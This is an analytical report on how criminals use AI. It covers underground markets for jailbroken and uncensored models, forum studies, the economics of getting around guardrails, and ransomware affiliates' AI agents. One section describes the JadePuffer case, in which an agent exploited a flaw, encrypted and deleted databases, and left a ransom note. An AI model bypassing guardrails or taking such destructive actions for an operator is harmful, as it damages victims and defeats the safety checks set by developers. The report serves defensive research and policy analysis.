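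Cybercrime became an industry despite distrust among criminals. Lusthaus (2025) points to online marketplaces and groups organized much like companies, including the ransomware gangs DarkSide and REvil. These groups still have to work to check their partners, and police pressure makes this harder. In May 2024 police in several countries began Operation Endgame, a campaign against the suppliers and money launderers behind ransomware. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) reports that affiliates afterward complained of scams and impersonators, and that ransomware operators vetted applicants more strictly. Stricter vetting keeps out paying customers as well as some informants.

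### How quickly supply recovers after a takedown

Police have shut down booters often enough for researchers to measure the effects. After the FBI seized the websites of 15 booters in December 2018, the number of attacks recovered within weeks, and large surviving booters took over much of the business. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber et al., 2019) found that one of the seized booters had registered a spare web address six months earlier, and that its new site was among the world's million most visited three days after the seizure.

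Police in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands began a more ambitious campaign in December 2022. They seized 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating, and arrested several people. The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. Vu and colleagues worked with the police and hosted the pages that replaced the seized sites, which let them count the visitors who still arrived.

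| Measure | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20% to 40%, for at most about six weeks | No clear change |

Most of the replacement sites had nearly the same names as the originals, and operators gave customers extra days to make up for the interruption. But after the December seizures, the replacements had 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals. Attacks still recovered, perhaps because customers found other booters or methods. The two largest booters had survived both rounds of seizures. Even the six-week drop in attacks may be partly seasonal, since attacks often fall around Christmas.

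The December seizures permanently closed 23 booters, and two of their operators offered their web addresses and source code for sale. Such sales could help newcomers get started, so closing a service can spread the tool behind it. Forum users also became more worried about arrest and less likely to describe booters as legal. Vu and colleagues think repeated action like this could make the services harder to advertise, trust and run on a large scale, even if determined operators keep going.

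Ransomware groups can also recover quickly. LockBit was back online a week after an international police operation against it in 2024. But a ransomware gang depends more on its reputation than a booter does, because affiliates trust it with their shares of much larger payments, so it may not regain its former business when it comes back online.

### What this suggests about AI

The first criminals to profit from AI will probably be those who have already automated most of their work. A group that runs thousands of fake accounts can add a language model to its existing software and spread the cost over many attempts. Someone starting from nothing would still need hosting, customers and a way to collect money.

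Early evidence fits this. Hughes and colleagues reported in March 2026 that generative AI had mainly affected search-engine manipulation, social media bots and some romance scams, all of which were already highly automated. On the forums they studied, low-skilled users got little from AI coding assistants and often preferred ready-made scripts. AI agents have improved since then, so the finding about low-skilled users may not last.

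RUSI argues that criminals mostly innovate when their profits fall. A better way of breaking in may not help a gang that lacks the staff to deal with its victims. When the Cl0p ransomware group stole data from more than a thousand organizations through one software flaw, it apparently struggled to deal with all the victims. RUSI expects AI to help more with sorting through stolen data, a task that a specialist might later offer as a service.

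For an AI ability to spread widely among criminals, someone usually has to package it with a simple interface, hosting, payments and support. Hughes and colleagues describe a hypothetical extreme of this packaging, a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that one person could run with little skill. Sellers already offer AI products to criminals, but these products can be worthless, as can the stolen cards that scammers sell.

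Sometimes a legitimate company has already packaged a model into an easy-to-use service. In early 2026, people used the Grok image generator, built into the social network X, to make sexualized pictures of real people without their consent. They did not have to adapt the model or buy anything from a criminal. AI agents could also reduce the need for criminal services if they become good enough at installing software and fixing their own mistakes, since that is much of what a criminal service's support staff do.

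Police can still act against a service built on an open-weight model, because it needs a web address, advertising and a way to get paid. But its operator can rebuild it around the same downloaded file, much as booter operators reopened within hours.

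## The underground market for AI tools

In 2023 a seller on hacking forums began offering WormGPT for €109 a month. It was a chatbot for criminals that was supposed to work like ChatGPT without guardrails. The seller closed it within months, blaming media pressure. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) traced 84 payments worth $28,325 to WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses between July 20 and September 12, 2023. The researchers say the amounts matched the service's prices, but that is hard to see from the averages of about $990 for Bitcoin payments and $27 for Ethereum payments. The payments also don't show how many customers got to use WormGPT. The researchers paid and never received access, and several forum users complained of the same thing.

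In the second quarter of 2024, people who said they had developed a chatbot of this kind admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT." It ran on GPT-J 6B, an old open-weight model, and they wrote that anyone could get similar results with the same model. Hughes and colleagues quote the post but withheld the product's name and altered the wording to protect forum users. WormGPT's seller also claimed to use GPT-J 6B, so its customers were apparently renting a model they could have downloaded for free.

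### The market in 2023

Lin and colleagues searched 13,353 listings posted on nine criminal markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 25 advertisements for 14 AI services. They also found 198 free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two legitimate websites where users build and share chatbots, for a total of 212. Six of the eight underlying models they identified were closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only two of the free projects used an open-weight model. Nearly all the others combined a closed model with a jailbreak, so they worked only until the model's developer noticed and blocked them.

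The researchers bought or were given access to nine of the services and asked them for malicious code, phishing emails and fake websites. Depending on the service, between 5% and 67% of the responses to coding requests contained code that compiled. The services also produced 22 working programs meant to exploit two published software flaws, but none broke in. The 83 people surveyed recognized 78% of the services' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before the release of GPT-3.5.

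Higher prices did not mean better tools. BadGPT, at $120 a month, did worse on most measures than Evil-GPT, which cost a one-time fee of $10. One would expect this in a market where buyers cannot inspect the tools before buying them.

The models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, so these tests are a poor guide to what a criminal can buy now, but the way the services failed is still relevant. When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. Two more services disappeared along with their websites. By March 2024 only four of the nine services were still running, although 24 of the 25 advertisements were still up.

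### Uncensored open-weight models

Sellers who use open weights do not have to worry about a developer retiring the model. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models. Uncensored models answer harmful requests, either because nobody trained them to refuse or because someone removed that training.

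The site held more than 700,000 language models, too many to test one by one, so the researchers used the relationships between models to identify uncensored ones. They collected 17,104 candidates, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored," and recorded which older models and training data each one came from. They labeled 2,436 using their descriptions, half as uncensored and half as not, and trained a neural network to classify the rest. A model fine-tuned on harmful answers, for example, is probably uncensored even if it is not described that way.

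By July 2025 this method had identified 11,598 uncensored models. The network correctly classified 99% of the labeled models that were not in its training data. The researchers also tested 84 of the uncensored models directly. These models answered 69% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for 22 ordinary models.

The total exaggerates how much choice criminals have. About three-quarters of the models are compressed copies of others, made to run on cheaper hardware. The list also includes general-purpose models that never had guardrails, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which people had downloaded almost 20 million times, presumably mostly for ordinary purposes. But removing guardrails clearly works. Models trained or fine-tuned on uncensored data answered 78% of harmful requests, compared with 21% for the models they were based on.

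Lin and colleagues found much less evidence of crime. They identified 52 websites that ran on uncensored models. Of these sites, 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. They also found 229 free programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, most of them harmless and none designed for hacking. They counted erotic role-play as malicious. This definition is broad, but users of one site, Muah.AI, reportedly wrote role-play prompts about child sexual abuse.

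The researchers found only 32 listings about uncensored models among 16,106 on three criminal forums. Twenty promoted products, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to run an uncensored model at home instead of paying for a service. These counts don't measure how often criminals use such models, because someone who runs one privately has no reason to advertise it.

### What sellers offer now

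The table shows asking prices from 2025 and 2026, taken from Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* (2026), ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, which covers a June 2026 talk by Cynthia Kaiser of the anti-ransomware company Halcyon. All the security companies in the rest of this section sell products or services against the threats they describe.

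| Product | What the buyer gets | Asking price | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | A website or chat bot that passes requests to someone else's model | $15 or $50 a month for a WormGPT copy | The model's developer blocks it, or the seller disappears |
| Jailbreak instructions | Prompts to use on a mainstream chatbot | About $30 | The developer fixes the weakness |
| Account for a closed model | Someone else's login, or one opened for resale | From 10 cents, or $140 to $600 for special access | The owner or developer closes it |
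| Access key | A code that lets software use a closed model | 80% below the official price | The owner or developer cancels it |
| Hosted open-weight model | A modified model on the seller's servers | $30 to $200 a month | The servers go down, or the seller reads the requests |
| Custom work | AI built into the buyer's own software | $1,500 to more than $8,000 | The buyer has no legal remedy if it fails |
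| Fake identity, photo or video | Images and documents for passing identity checks | $5 to $50 | The bank or website detects the fake |
| Live face or voice imitation | Software for deceiving people during calls | $1,000 to $10,000 | The victim or the platform notices |

Most of these chatbots still depend on a model someone else built, according to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026). WormGPT is now a brand name that unrelated sellers reuse. Recent versions often pass requests to models such as Grok or Mixtral, with added instructions meant to get around the guardrails. Mixtral's weights are public, so some customers are again paying for access to a model they could run themselves. Another service, Xanthorox, was marketed as an independent model, but Google found that it relied on jailbroken commercial ones.

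Security companies disagree about how stable this market is. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes it as consolidating around a handful of established sellers. In the first half of 2026, Trellix found offers with price tiers, support channels and regular updates. Rapid7 also sees these signs of commercialization, but considers the market volatile and many of the services short-lived or deceptive. Rapid7's caution seems justified, because a seller can advertise support and updates without providing either.

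Some hosted services do work. In April 2025 Group-IB confirmed that Nytheon AI, a chatbot sold by subscription on Telegram, would answer without ethical restrictions. Its sellers claim that it combines several open-weight models, including versions of DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama. They host it on the Tor network, which hides the servers' location. Group-IB knew of at least three sellers of such self-hosted chatbots and estimated that they had more than 1,000 customers in total. If 1,000 customers paid the advertised $30 to $200 a month, the sellers would take in $360,000 to $2.4 million a year. Ransomware groups received more than 300 times the higher figure in 2025.

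Halcyon reports that jailbroken and stolen AI services make up most of what is for sale and are the cheapest. A stolen account can be worth more than the AI access it provides if it contains the owner's customer data, source code or legal drafts. Buyers also want accounts from programs in which AI companies give vetted security teams less restricted access to their models. One seller raised the price of such an account from $140 to as much as $600, citing high demand, but ReliaQuest could not verify that the offer was real. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes two sellers of AI access who were new to the forums but quickly attracted interest and endorsements.

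Buyers who want more than a chatbot can hire someone to build what they need. Sophos has noticed more offers to hire or partner with AI specialists since the start of 2026. In March a forum user with a good reputation announced Leak Bazaar, a market that is supposed to use machine learning to sort stolen company data so that customers can buy only the parts they want. RUSI had expected specialists to offer this kind of work as a service. Sophos did not test Leak Bazaar, and it warned that sellers also label established hacking tools as AI to make them look new.

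Sellers of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of a person) offer both finished files and software. The cheap files are mostly for opening accounts under false identities. The most expensive software changes a caller's face during a live video call, and its customers are mostly large scam operations, according to Group-IB. One seller, Haotian AI, has more than 11,000 subscribers on Telegram, though many may never have bought anything.

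Kaiser showed a tool whose seller claims a 92% success rate against identity checks. Defenders can also improve their checks. After Group-IB introduced new detection rules at one financial institution in late November 2024, the number of new devices linked to deepfake fraud fell from 64 that month to two in December. However, the count would not include any fraudsters who learned to get past the new rules.

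### How much advertisement counts can show

Halcyon analyzed 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five criminal markets, and found that posts about AI rose from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026. It is not entirely clear what the count includes. Infosecurity Magazine described the posts as mentioning AI, which could include questions or arguments about it, while CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026) called them "AI utility posts," which sounds more like advertisements for tools.

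Even if every post were an advertisement, there could be far fewer products than posts. Kaiser explained that sellers use websites, forums, Telegram channels and automated sales bots as backups for one another, so they can keep selling if one closes. A hundred sellers who each advertised once a week in four places would produce 1,600 posts in February. In the 2023 data from Lin and colleagues, one seller was responsible for 11 of the 25 advertisements.

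The choice of dates also affects the measured growth. Group-IB reported that new forum threads with AI terms in the title rose by 371% between 2019 and 2025, but almost all of that growth came in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The number then stayed about the same, at 24,084 threads in 2023 and 23,621 in 2025. Group-IB also highlighted a 176% rise in posts about using AI to abuse online services between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, but the number of these posts had fallen by half by the third quarter of 2025.

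Group-IB's figures end before the rise that Halcyon reported, so they cannot rule out a real surge in early 2026. Sophos noticed an increase in hiring at about the same time, which suggests that interest did grow. But a rise from 38 posts to 1,486 is weak evidence of how much it grew, because the starting number is small and the period is short.

A surge in advertisements would not necessarily mean more sales or attacks. An advertisement leads to a crime only if someone buys the product, receives it and uses it successfully on a victim. In 2023 the researchers paid three sellers, including WormGPT's, and received nothing. Counting advertisements can also understate use, since criminals who download a model or open an ordinary account do not need this market. Flashpoint reported in mid-2026 that individual criminals were increasingly running automated tools on their own computers and so needed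 underground services less.

### Running, renting or stealing a model

A criminal who wants a capable model can run open weights, rent a wrapper or use stolen access to a closed model.

| | Run open weights | Rent a wrapper | Steal access to a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A laptop for small models, expensive or rented machines for the largest | None beyond an ordinary computer or phone | None beyond an ordinary computer or phone |
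| Skill | Enough to install and maintain the model, though forum guides help | Very little | Little for ordinary requests, more if the task needs a jailbreak |
| Quality | Limited by the hardware, and usually below the best closed models | Depends on a model that the seller may not reveal | The best available, if the guardrails allow the task |
| Privacy | High on the criminal's own computer, lower on rented machines | The seller can read everything, and so may the developer of the underlying model | The developer can read the requests, and the account's owner may notice them |
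| Chance of being cut off | Very low on the criminal's own computer | High, because the seller, the web host or the developer can end the service | High, because the owner or the developer can end the access |

Running an open-weight model is rarely the cheapest option for light use. Suppose a suitable computer costs $2,000 and lasts 20 months, or $100 a month before electricity. Someone who needs a few emails translated would spend less on a $15 subscription or a 10-cent account. Heavy use can make the computer cheaper. With access keys at 80% off, a group whose use would cost $500 a month at official prices pays $100, the same as for the computer. A group whose use would cost $2,000 pays $400, so switching to the computer would save it $300 a month. This assumes that one computer can handle all the work and that the open-weight model is good enough.

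Whether the model is good enough depends on the task. Hughes and colleagues, whose data end in December 2025, found that models run offline gave forum users much worse results, were slow and needed a lot of computing power. Newer open-weight models have probably narrowed that gap. ReliaQuest reported in 2026 that forum users increasingly preferred uncensored open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral, even though these could not match the best closed models. The users valued privacy and predictable behavior, and complained that mainstream models' guardrails kept getting stricter.

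Open weights are therefore most attractive for steady, high-volume work that an average model can do but a closed model might refuse, especially when the work must not be interrupted. One example is a scam call center that Group-IB uncovered in June 2025. Its software transcribed conversations with victims as they happened, and an open-weight model suggested what the caller should say next. If the call center had used a closed model through a stolen account, the model's developer could have cut off the suggestions in the middle of a call.

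Stolen access is better for a short task that needs the strongest model, if the criminal can get past the guardrails. This probably explains why buyers would pay hundreds of dollars for a vetted security account when ordinary stolen accounts cost cents.

Wrappers are easy to use but difficult to sell. When a wrapper runs on a closed model, one customer's behavior can get the shared account banned for everyone. Sellers can build on open weights instead, but then skilled customers can download the same model and stop paying. The remaining customers are mainly people who could not set up a model themselves, and they are also the least able to tell whether the product is any good.

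## What criminals say about AI on their own forums

Besides buying and selling, forum members ask each other for help, complain about tools that failed and show off what they have built, so their conversations give some idea of whether AI works for the people who try it. Hughes and colleagues did the larger of two recent studies of these conversations, using CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has copied from criminal forums and chat channels.

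### How the researchers chose what to read

The researchers searched for words such as "GPT," "Claude" and "machine learning" and found 808,526 threads. They dropped threads that began before November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. This left 97,895, the last of them from December 2025.

A topic model, a program that groups texts with similar content, sorted these threads into 122 topics, of which the researchers picked out 11 about AI. The model was only a rough guide, because in a check against six forum boards devoted to AI, it failed to place 43.7% of the threads in any topic.

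They then drew three samples to read closely. The first was 300 random threads spread across forums and dates, and the second was 300 random threads from the different topics. For the third, they used an open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to search all 97,895 threads for those about programming or hacking with AI. The search took four days and produced 2,603 threads, which brought the total to 3,203. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

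The threads the model chose were longer and more detailed than the others, and about 80% were relevant. But anyone who read only those threads would have thought that criminals mainly used AI to write code, because the researchers had told the model to look for that. In the random samples, the researchers found far more common uses, including some that were absent from the threads the model chose. The model also labeled its choices, for example as cases where AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, but nearly all the labels were wrong.

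### Two extreme cases

Hughes and colleagues compared what they read with two imagined extremes. In the upper one, the "crime-gang-in-a-box" or "Stand-Alone Complex," AI agents would do most of the work that criminals now buy from one another. Their owners would still have to repair unreliable tools and respond to the police and technology companies. They would also compete for the same infected machines, servers and customers, which could lead to more conflict between criminals.

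The lower extreme is "vibercrime." The name comes from vibe coding, in which someone describes a program in ordinary language and lets a model write it. Skilled criminals save time this way but lose some of it checking the results. More beginners may enter the business, selling fragile tools they don't understand. But the ways criminals make money and divide the work stay the same.

The researchers concluded that even vibercrime might overstate what had happened by the end of 2025.

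### Where AI caught on

The automated schemes in which forum members adopted AI mostly earn very little per attempt. One is search manipulation, in which people fill websites with text, push them up Google's rankings and collect advertising money. From 2024 many of them complained of falling income, which they blamed on chatbots and on the AI summaries above Google's search results. They responded by using language models to produce more pages, to make up for earning less from each one. The models made the extra pages easier to produce, but users still did a lot of editing by hand to keep Google from ranking their sites lower.

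Some users had started trying to influence chatbots' answers. One claimed to own more than 30% of the sources ChatGPT used for a niche subject, but had not gained any visitors from this.

In romance fraud and the related trade in fake sexual conversations, some members used AI to handle more victims at once. Others used it to make more convincing images and voices for a small number of victims, or to get fake accounts past identity checks. AI also created problems for these fraudsters, who believed that some potential victims now turned to chatbots for romance and that others had become more suspicious of strangers online. A few recommended going back to real conversations and charging more for them.

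Many of the schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. In a 2023 discussion of AI-generated influencers, one member predicted that if 5,000 people on the forum copied the idea, 4,995 would fail.

### Why beginners gained little

The forum users who got programming help from chatbots were mainly people who could already program. They asked about error messages and routine code, much as they had used search engines, and many of their success stories were about legitimate jobs or hobbies. One user had tried ten scripts for summarizing email without success before ChatGPT wrote one that worked. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware.

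Beginners often could not tell which part of a program had failed, so they did not know what to ask the model to fix. They also had little need for new programs, because forum members sold or gave away ready-made scripts. When one user posted a method for disguising malware with DeepSeek's help, another replied that a security analyst dealing with malware like that could finish a day's work in an hour.

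Many beginners also came to the forums to learn from other people and belong to a group, which is probably one reason criminal chatbots were not very useful as teachers. Members resented AI-written posts for a similar reason.

AI could still increase crime by putting people out of work. According to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, some forum members feared losing their day jobs in IT, which could push them and others further into crime. These people would be skilled, unlike the beginners who worry many policymakers.

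### Guardrails that criminals can get around

From late 2024, forum members had increasing trouble getting past the guardrails on the main chatbots. Jailbreaks became hard to find and usually worked for a week at most, although many users considered DeepSeek less restricted than the American models. Hughes and colleagues argue that guardrails are useful even when criminals can bypass them, because the added cost and delay make it hard to build a large, stable business on a model.

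Suppose a group earns $200 a day while its jailbreak works and nothing while it looks for another. If a jailbreak lasts L days and the search for the next one takes S days, the group can work for this share of the time:

L / (L + S)

If each jailbreak lasts five days and finding the next one takes two, the service works 71% of the time and the group takes in an average of $143 a day. If each jailbreak lasted 60 days, the average would be $194. The group also has to pay whoever does the searching, and it may lose customers who expected the service to work every day.

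An open-weight model avoids these interruptions because a jailbreak keeps working on a downloaded copy. In this example, the group would earn more by switching if an open-weight model brought in more than $143 a day after its extra costs. Many forum members still found offline models too slow and weak, but more groups will profit from switching as these models improve. Guardrails on closed models will then cost criminals less money.

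ReliaQuest similarly judged in 2026 that guardrails are worthwhile if they push criminals from the best models to weaker ones, even though they do not stop criminals from using AI.

Evidence from criminals' own computers is less encouraging. Cisco Talos, part of a company that sells security products, collected records of what criminals had typed into AI tools. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that guardrails gave little protection and that most users got the models to comply without sophisticated techniques. When one model refused a request, its user switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task.

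These records are better evidence of how models respond to criminals than forum complaints are. But they come from people who kept using AI, so they would exclude anyone who gave up because of the guardrails. They are also more recent than the forum posts, and the tools had changed by then. Biasini does agree with the forum researchers that skill matters. Novices built malicious tools that worked but could not improve them much, while experts achieved far more.

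Prices might also show whether guardrails have weakened. In 2023 a forum member was selling fake nude pictures of real women for $1 each, or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices over time, since customers have little reason to pay for something an ordinary chatbot will make for them. But competition between sellers could also lower prices, so a fall would not necessarily mean weaker guardrails.

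### A second study, with more exclusive forums

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) covers a shorter period but includes forums that admit only invited or vetted members. Its data came from Flare, a security company that monitors criminal forums and employs Paquette. Flare's AI search tool returned 12,707 threads when asked how people discussed AI and its malicious uses. After reviewing summaries of the threads, the researchers kept 163, with messages from 1,661 people. They excluded discussions of sexual images and automated cryptocurrency investing, along with posts that merely listed AI tools.

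| | Hughes and colleagues | Dupont and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2022 to December 2025 | January to July 2025 |
| Forums | Open to anyone | 21, from beginner to invitation-only |
| Threads found | 97,895 | 12,707 |
| Threads in the final sample | 3,203 | 163 |
| How they chose them | Two random samples and one AI selection | AI search, then human review |

XSS and Exploit, two of the more exclusive forums, supplied 45% of the 163 threads. Dupont and colleagues rated nearly a third of the conversations as technically advanced, so their sample included more than speculation by beginners.

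The enthusiasts discussed ambitious plans, including rehearsing scam calls with a chatbot, giving call-center workers live advice on what to tell victims, and having AI agents negotiate ransoms without supervision. In March 2025 members of Exploit asked for an AI section. "We are lagging behind, comrades," one wrote, and the forum created the section.

Others complained that AI-written code was full of mistakes and that models could not handle complex tasks. Some skeptics questioned their own motives. One argued that good malware requires original thinking, then wrote, "I am probably trying to protect my job out here."

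Experienced users feared being traced, and generally believed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police. One advised members to treat every new conversation with a chatbot as if they were in an investigator's office. Criminal AI services were not a safe alternative, because the police might be running them as a trap, or the seller might secretly take the stolen data that customers entered. Only about 3% of the topics that Dupont and colleagues recorded concerned such fears, but the most cautious criminals are probably the least likely to post.

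Forum members could avoid some of these risks by running a model on their own computers. They liked open-weight models for their privacy and looser restrictions, but disagreed about their quality. Some praised DeepSeek's speed, but one XSS user told people who recommended local models that they would never get "even 1% of the speed, power and depth" of commercial ones.

Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal AI use was still experimental in mid-2025. They used Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread, in which the first 2.5% of users are innovators and the next 13.5% are early adopters. They judged that criminals were at the innovator stage, but did not measure how many used AI.

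### Where the studies agree

Both groups of researchers found plenty of interest in AI but little evidence that it had changed how cybercrime works. They also found that AI helped criminals more with fraud than with writing malware, and that many users were disappointed with criminal chatbots. In an earlier review of forums, Sophos had reported that most users did not rely on AI for anything complex.

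This agreement gives the findings some support, since the two studies used different data and different kinds of forums. But Dupont and colleagues found all their threads through an AI search, the method that gave Hughes and colleagues a misleading picture when used alone. Human reviewers removed irrelevant threads but could not add those the search had missed. The results are therefore better evidence of what criminals discuss when AI comes up than of how often they use it.

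### How much silence proves

Hughes and colleagues saw few signs of success and inferred that few criminals had succeeded. The strength of this inference depends on how likely a success was to show up on the forums.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new AI method is spreading among criminals, and an 80% chance that forums would reveal it if it were. If researchers find no sign of it there, the probability that it is spreading falls to about 17%. With only a 30% chance that forums would reveal it, the probability falls only to 41%.

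Successful criminals have good reasons to say nothing, because sharing a method helps competitors and may attract the police. In 2023 one forum member wrote that the successful minority "would never want to attract any attention." *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports that, according to Sophos, the loudest supporters and opponents dominated discussions in 2026, while some criminals may have been testing AI quietly. An unknown number of posts also come from security analysts pretending to be criminals.

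Much of the conversation has moved off the forums, too. In November 2025 Flare collected about 150,000 posts a day from forums and markets, and more than 240 million messages in total from over 87,000 Telegram channels. Even if that total covers the whole month, it comes to 8 million messages a day, more than 50 times the number of posts. Many may be spam or repeated advertisements, but Dupont and colleagues sampled no Telegram channels at all. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that criminals may have moved to Telegram, Discord and YouTube.

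People may also stop talking about a method because it works. In the larger study, discussion of AI-written articles peaked early, then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues interpret this as a sign of success, since members who had learned what worked no longer needed to ask.

In response to these doubts, the researchers argue that successful methods would have produced a visible secondary market. Even if the inventors kept quiet, other people would have sold tools, guides and setup help, as they did with earlier criminal technology. Sellers also had strong reason to advertise real results, because so many members were interested in AI. The researchers add that the forums are still large enough for methods developed elsewhere to reach them.

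This is convincing for methods that beginners could use, because a seller would have many potential customers. It is less convincing for a ransomware group that uses AI to improve its own work and doesn't want to help its competitors. The forums are therefore better evidence that AI had not transformed low-level cybercrime by 2025 than they are of what professional gangs were doing.

A secondary market may also fail to develop because ordinary AI products are good enough. When members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others told them to use legitimate companies' AI agents. But there was a lively trade in accounts for the main chatbots, so at least part of the expected market existed.

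AI products were more visible on exclusive forums. Hughes and colleagues found no products on open forums that used language models in a meaningful way, but in May 2025 a seller on Exploit, an exclusive forum, advertised software that would phone victims and talk to them like a person. Whether or not the software worked, the advert shows that studies of open forums can miss products already offered elsewhere.

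By 2026, demand for such work was easier to see. ReliaQuest found a forum user who asked for help building an AI call center and received many offers. In *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont told Help Net Security that researchers could track the share of criminal products that claim to use AI. A steady rise could show that criminals were moving beyond experiments.

### What the 2025 evidence cannot settle

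The larger study ends in December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built to test hacking ability. Sophos (2026) calls 2026 "the inflection point," when both the leading models and open-weight ones became capable enough to take over engineering work. If so, the complaints about weak offline models may already be out of date.

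Attacks in 2026 have also begun to test the forum researchers' conclusions. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) describes one in which a hacker reportedly used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites.

Security specialists still disagree about how much AI helps unskilled attackers. Sanabria (2026) argues in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* that AI has made poorly protected systems much easier to find and exploit. Sanabria points to the attackers behind the 2016 Uber breach, who had more than 100,000 working logins but had time to use only two before their arrest. If time was their constraint, AI could let similar criminals attack many more victims without becoming more skilled.

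Selena Larson of Proofpoint, which sells email security, sees less progress. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that attackers who rely on AI make many mistakes, and that there is little evidence their attacks have become more sophisticated. Both views could be right, since a criminal can use AI to carry out more attacks without carrying them out well.

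Dupont and colleagues propose that police flood criminal markets with fake AI products and plant stories about criminals whose use of AI gave them away. If police do this, researchers will have trouble telling whether forum complaints about AI come from disappointed criminals or from the police.

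## Ransomware groups and AI agents

Several ransomware affiliates left servers open to the internet in 2026, which let investigators read their tools, notes and conversations with AI agents. Affiliates have little reason to describe their methods on a forum, so these records are better evidence than forum posts of what working criminals do with AI. However, the records overrepresent careless people, and most of the investigators work for companies that sell security products or services.

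### Where extortion takes the most work

An extortion business has to find victims, get into their networks, spread to the computers that matter, steal or encrypt data, negotiate, and cash out. Leaked chats from The Gentlemen, a ransomware-as-a-service group that appeared around September 2025, show how few people can run one. The leak exposed nine accounts, according to Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026). The administrator, zeta88, ran the servers, built the encryption software and managed payouts. Other members broke into networks, checked stolen access or worked on tools, according to KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026).

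| Stage | What is scarce | AI use seen in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding victims | Judgment about who will pay | Agents scanned for weak systems and kept records of targets |
| Entry | Little, since brokers sell access for a few hundred dollars | Agents exploited published flaws |
| Spreading | Skilled people who can work in an unfamiliar network without raising an alarm | Agents tried commands, read the errors and tried again |
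| Theft or encryption | People to sort stolen files (encryption software is cheap) | Agents helped pick out files, and one encrypted and deleted databases |
| Negotiation | Patient staff who know what a victim can afford | One affiliate had AI tools for negotiation and pricing |
| Cashing out | Launderers whom the gang can trust | None in the main cases |

Even the first stage takes some business sense. One member of The Gentlemen told another that a utility with $20 million in revenue could be a better target than a manufacturer with $200 million, if a shutdown would put the utility under more pressure.

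The Gentlemen's use of AI was fairly ordinary. Zeta88 had a model write a control panel in three days, but warned that someone still had to understand and correct the code. Members discussed Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi for technical work, and one shared a version of Qwen with its trained refusals removed. Another suggested renting computing power to run Qwen on hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. KELA reports this only as a suggestion, so it is evidence of demand for open-weight models but not of what they achieved.

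AI-written malware can also work without being advanced. IBM analyzed Slopoly, a program probably written by AI that gave attackers continuing access to a victim's computer. It was described in its code comments as able to change its own code, but it could not.

### JadePuffer and the dispute over the first "agentic" ransomware

In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig announced what it considered the first documented case of an AI agent running a ransomware attack from start to finish. Sysdig named the operator JadePuffer. The agent entered a server through a published flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and used that server to attack a second one. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals along with entire databases, and left a ransom note.

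The evidence that a model wrote the commands is strong. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports that Sysdig captured more than 600 separate pieces of code, full of comments explaining each choice. Models add such comments by default, but people rarely write them in code they will use once. After one failed login, the agent produced a working 15-line correction within 31 seconds. It also acted on ordinary text planted on a target in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text.

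The evidence that no person helped is weaker. The agent logged in to the second server's database with an administrator's password. Sysdig does not know where the password came from, and the operator may have supplied it. Aaron Walton of Expel, another security company, objected that a person was directing the model and that later news reports had obscured this. In Scholes (2026), *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Walton also judged the operator unskilled.

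Two mistakes support this judgment. The agent displayed the encryption key once but never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note was also a well-known example from technical documentation. It belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins, but Clark could not tell whether the operator controlled it or the model had reproduced the example. If the wallet belonged to a stranger, JadePuffer could not have collected a ransom.

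Some coverage claims more than Sysdig's own account. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* says the agent stole data and negotiated with the victim. Clark describes a ransom note but no negotiation, and treats the theft as unverified because the only sign of it was a comment in the agent's code.

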